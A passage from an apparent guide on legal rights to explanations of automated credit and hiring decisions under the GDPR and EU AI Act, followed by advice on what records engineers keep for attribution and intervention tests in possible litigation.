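That missing information is closer to what the EU's Court of Justice had in mind in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian courts asked what that right covers.

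The court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

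"With no missed payment in the past year, you would have got the contract" states the result of an intervention test in plain language. The company can verify it by rerunning the model, and a court can do the same later. A chart of SHAP scores is harder to defend as an answer. It shows which data the model used, but a customer can't tell from "−0.30 for payment history" whether paying on time would have changed the decision.

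The court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. This disclosure partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because it lets someone outside the company see the model's details.

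Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that score individuals' credit and those that screen job applicants. Unlike the GDPR right, which is about automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when a human makes the final choice. In that case, an attribution score can't be the whole explanation. For example, if a recruiter rejected someone whom the software had ranked highly, the main element of the decision was the recruiter's reason.

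Under the Act as originally passed, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would delay the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in another chapter but depends on that classification, so anyone who wants to rely on it for a particular decision should first check the amended timetable. The GDPR right already applies and does not depend on the AI Act.

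### What an engineer should record

Regulation B requires lenders to keep most application records for 25 months, but an applicant generally has five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender that deletes everything at 25 months may be unable to defend itself. A lender that knows of an investigation or lawsuit has to keep the relevant records until the matter is resolved.

The draft note to Rule 707 gives a good idea of what the other side will ask about: what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. For each decision, the engineer should keep:

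- the model's weights or trees, the code that prepared the data, and a digital fingerprint of both, so that nobody can later dispute which version ran
- the input exactly as the model received it, after any recoding of columns such as age ranges
- the output, the approval threshold on that day, and any change a person made to the result
- the reasons or explanation sent to the applicant.

If the system calls an outside company's language model, the company may retire that model before a dispute starts. The engineer then can't rerun any tests, so the full prompts, settings and answers are the only evidence left. Each important test is worth running several times while the model is still available, to record how much the model's answers vary.

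For each attribution analysis, the file needs the settings that any report of the scores should state, plus the software version, the baseline records (not just a description of them), the method for filling in absent features and the random seeds. It should also include the original scores, before any rounding, conversion to absolute values or charting.

The file should also include the dated hypothesis the engineer wrote before each test and any analyses that failed. If an engineer tried 12 baselines and only one gave sex a score near zero, recording only that one would mislead a colleague, and an opposing lawyer who found the other 11 would use them to discredit the rest of the file. Because the opposing side can obtain such files, companies often involve their lawyers before a sensitive audit begins. Their involvement affects who can see the results, but engineers should still record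 them.

Intervention tests need the same care as attribution scores. For each test, the record should show which value the engineer changed, what else changed with it, how many decisions flipped in each direction, and how often decisions flip when the engineer changes nothing.

Before the file is closed, a colleague who didn't do the analysis should try to reproduce one result from the record alone. If the recorded score for Ms Novak's missed payment is −0.30 and the colleague gets −0.29, the difference may be sampling error, which the colleague can confirm using the recorded seeds and sample size. If the colleague gets −0.12, something is missing from the record, often the baseline, and it is much easier to find while the person who ran the analysis still remembers it.
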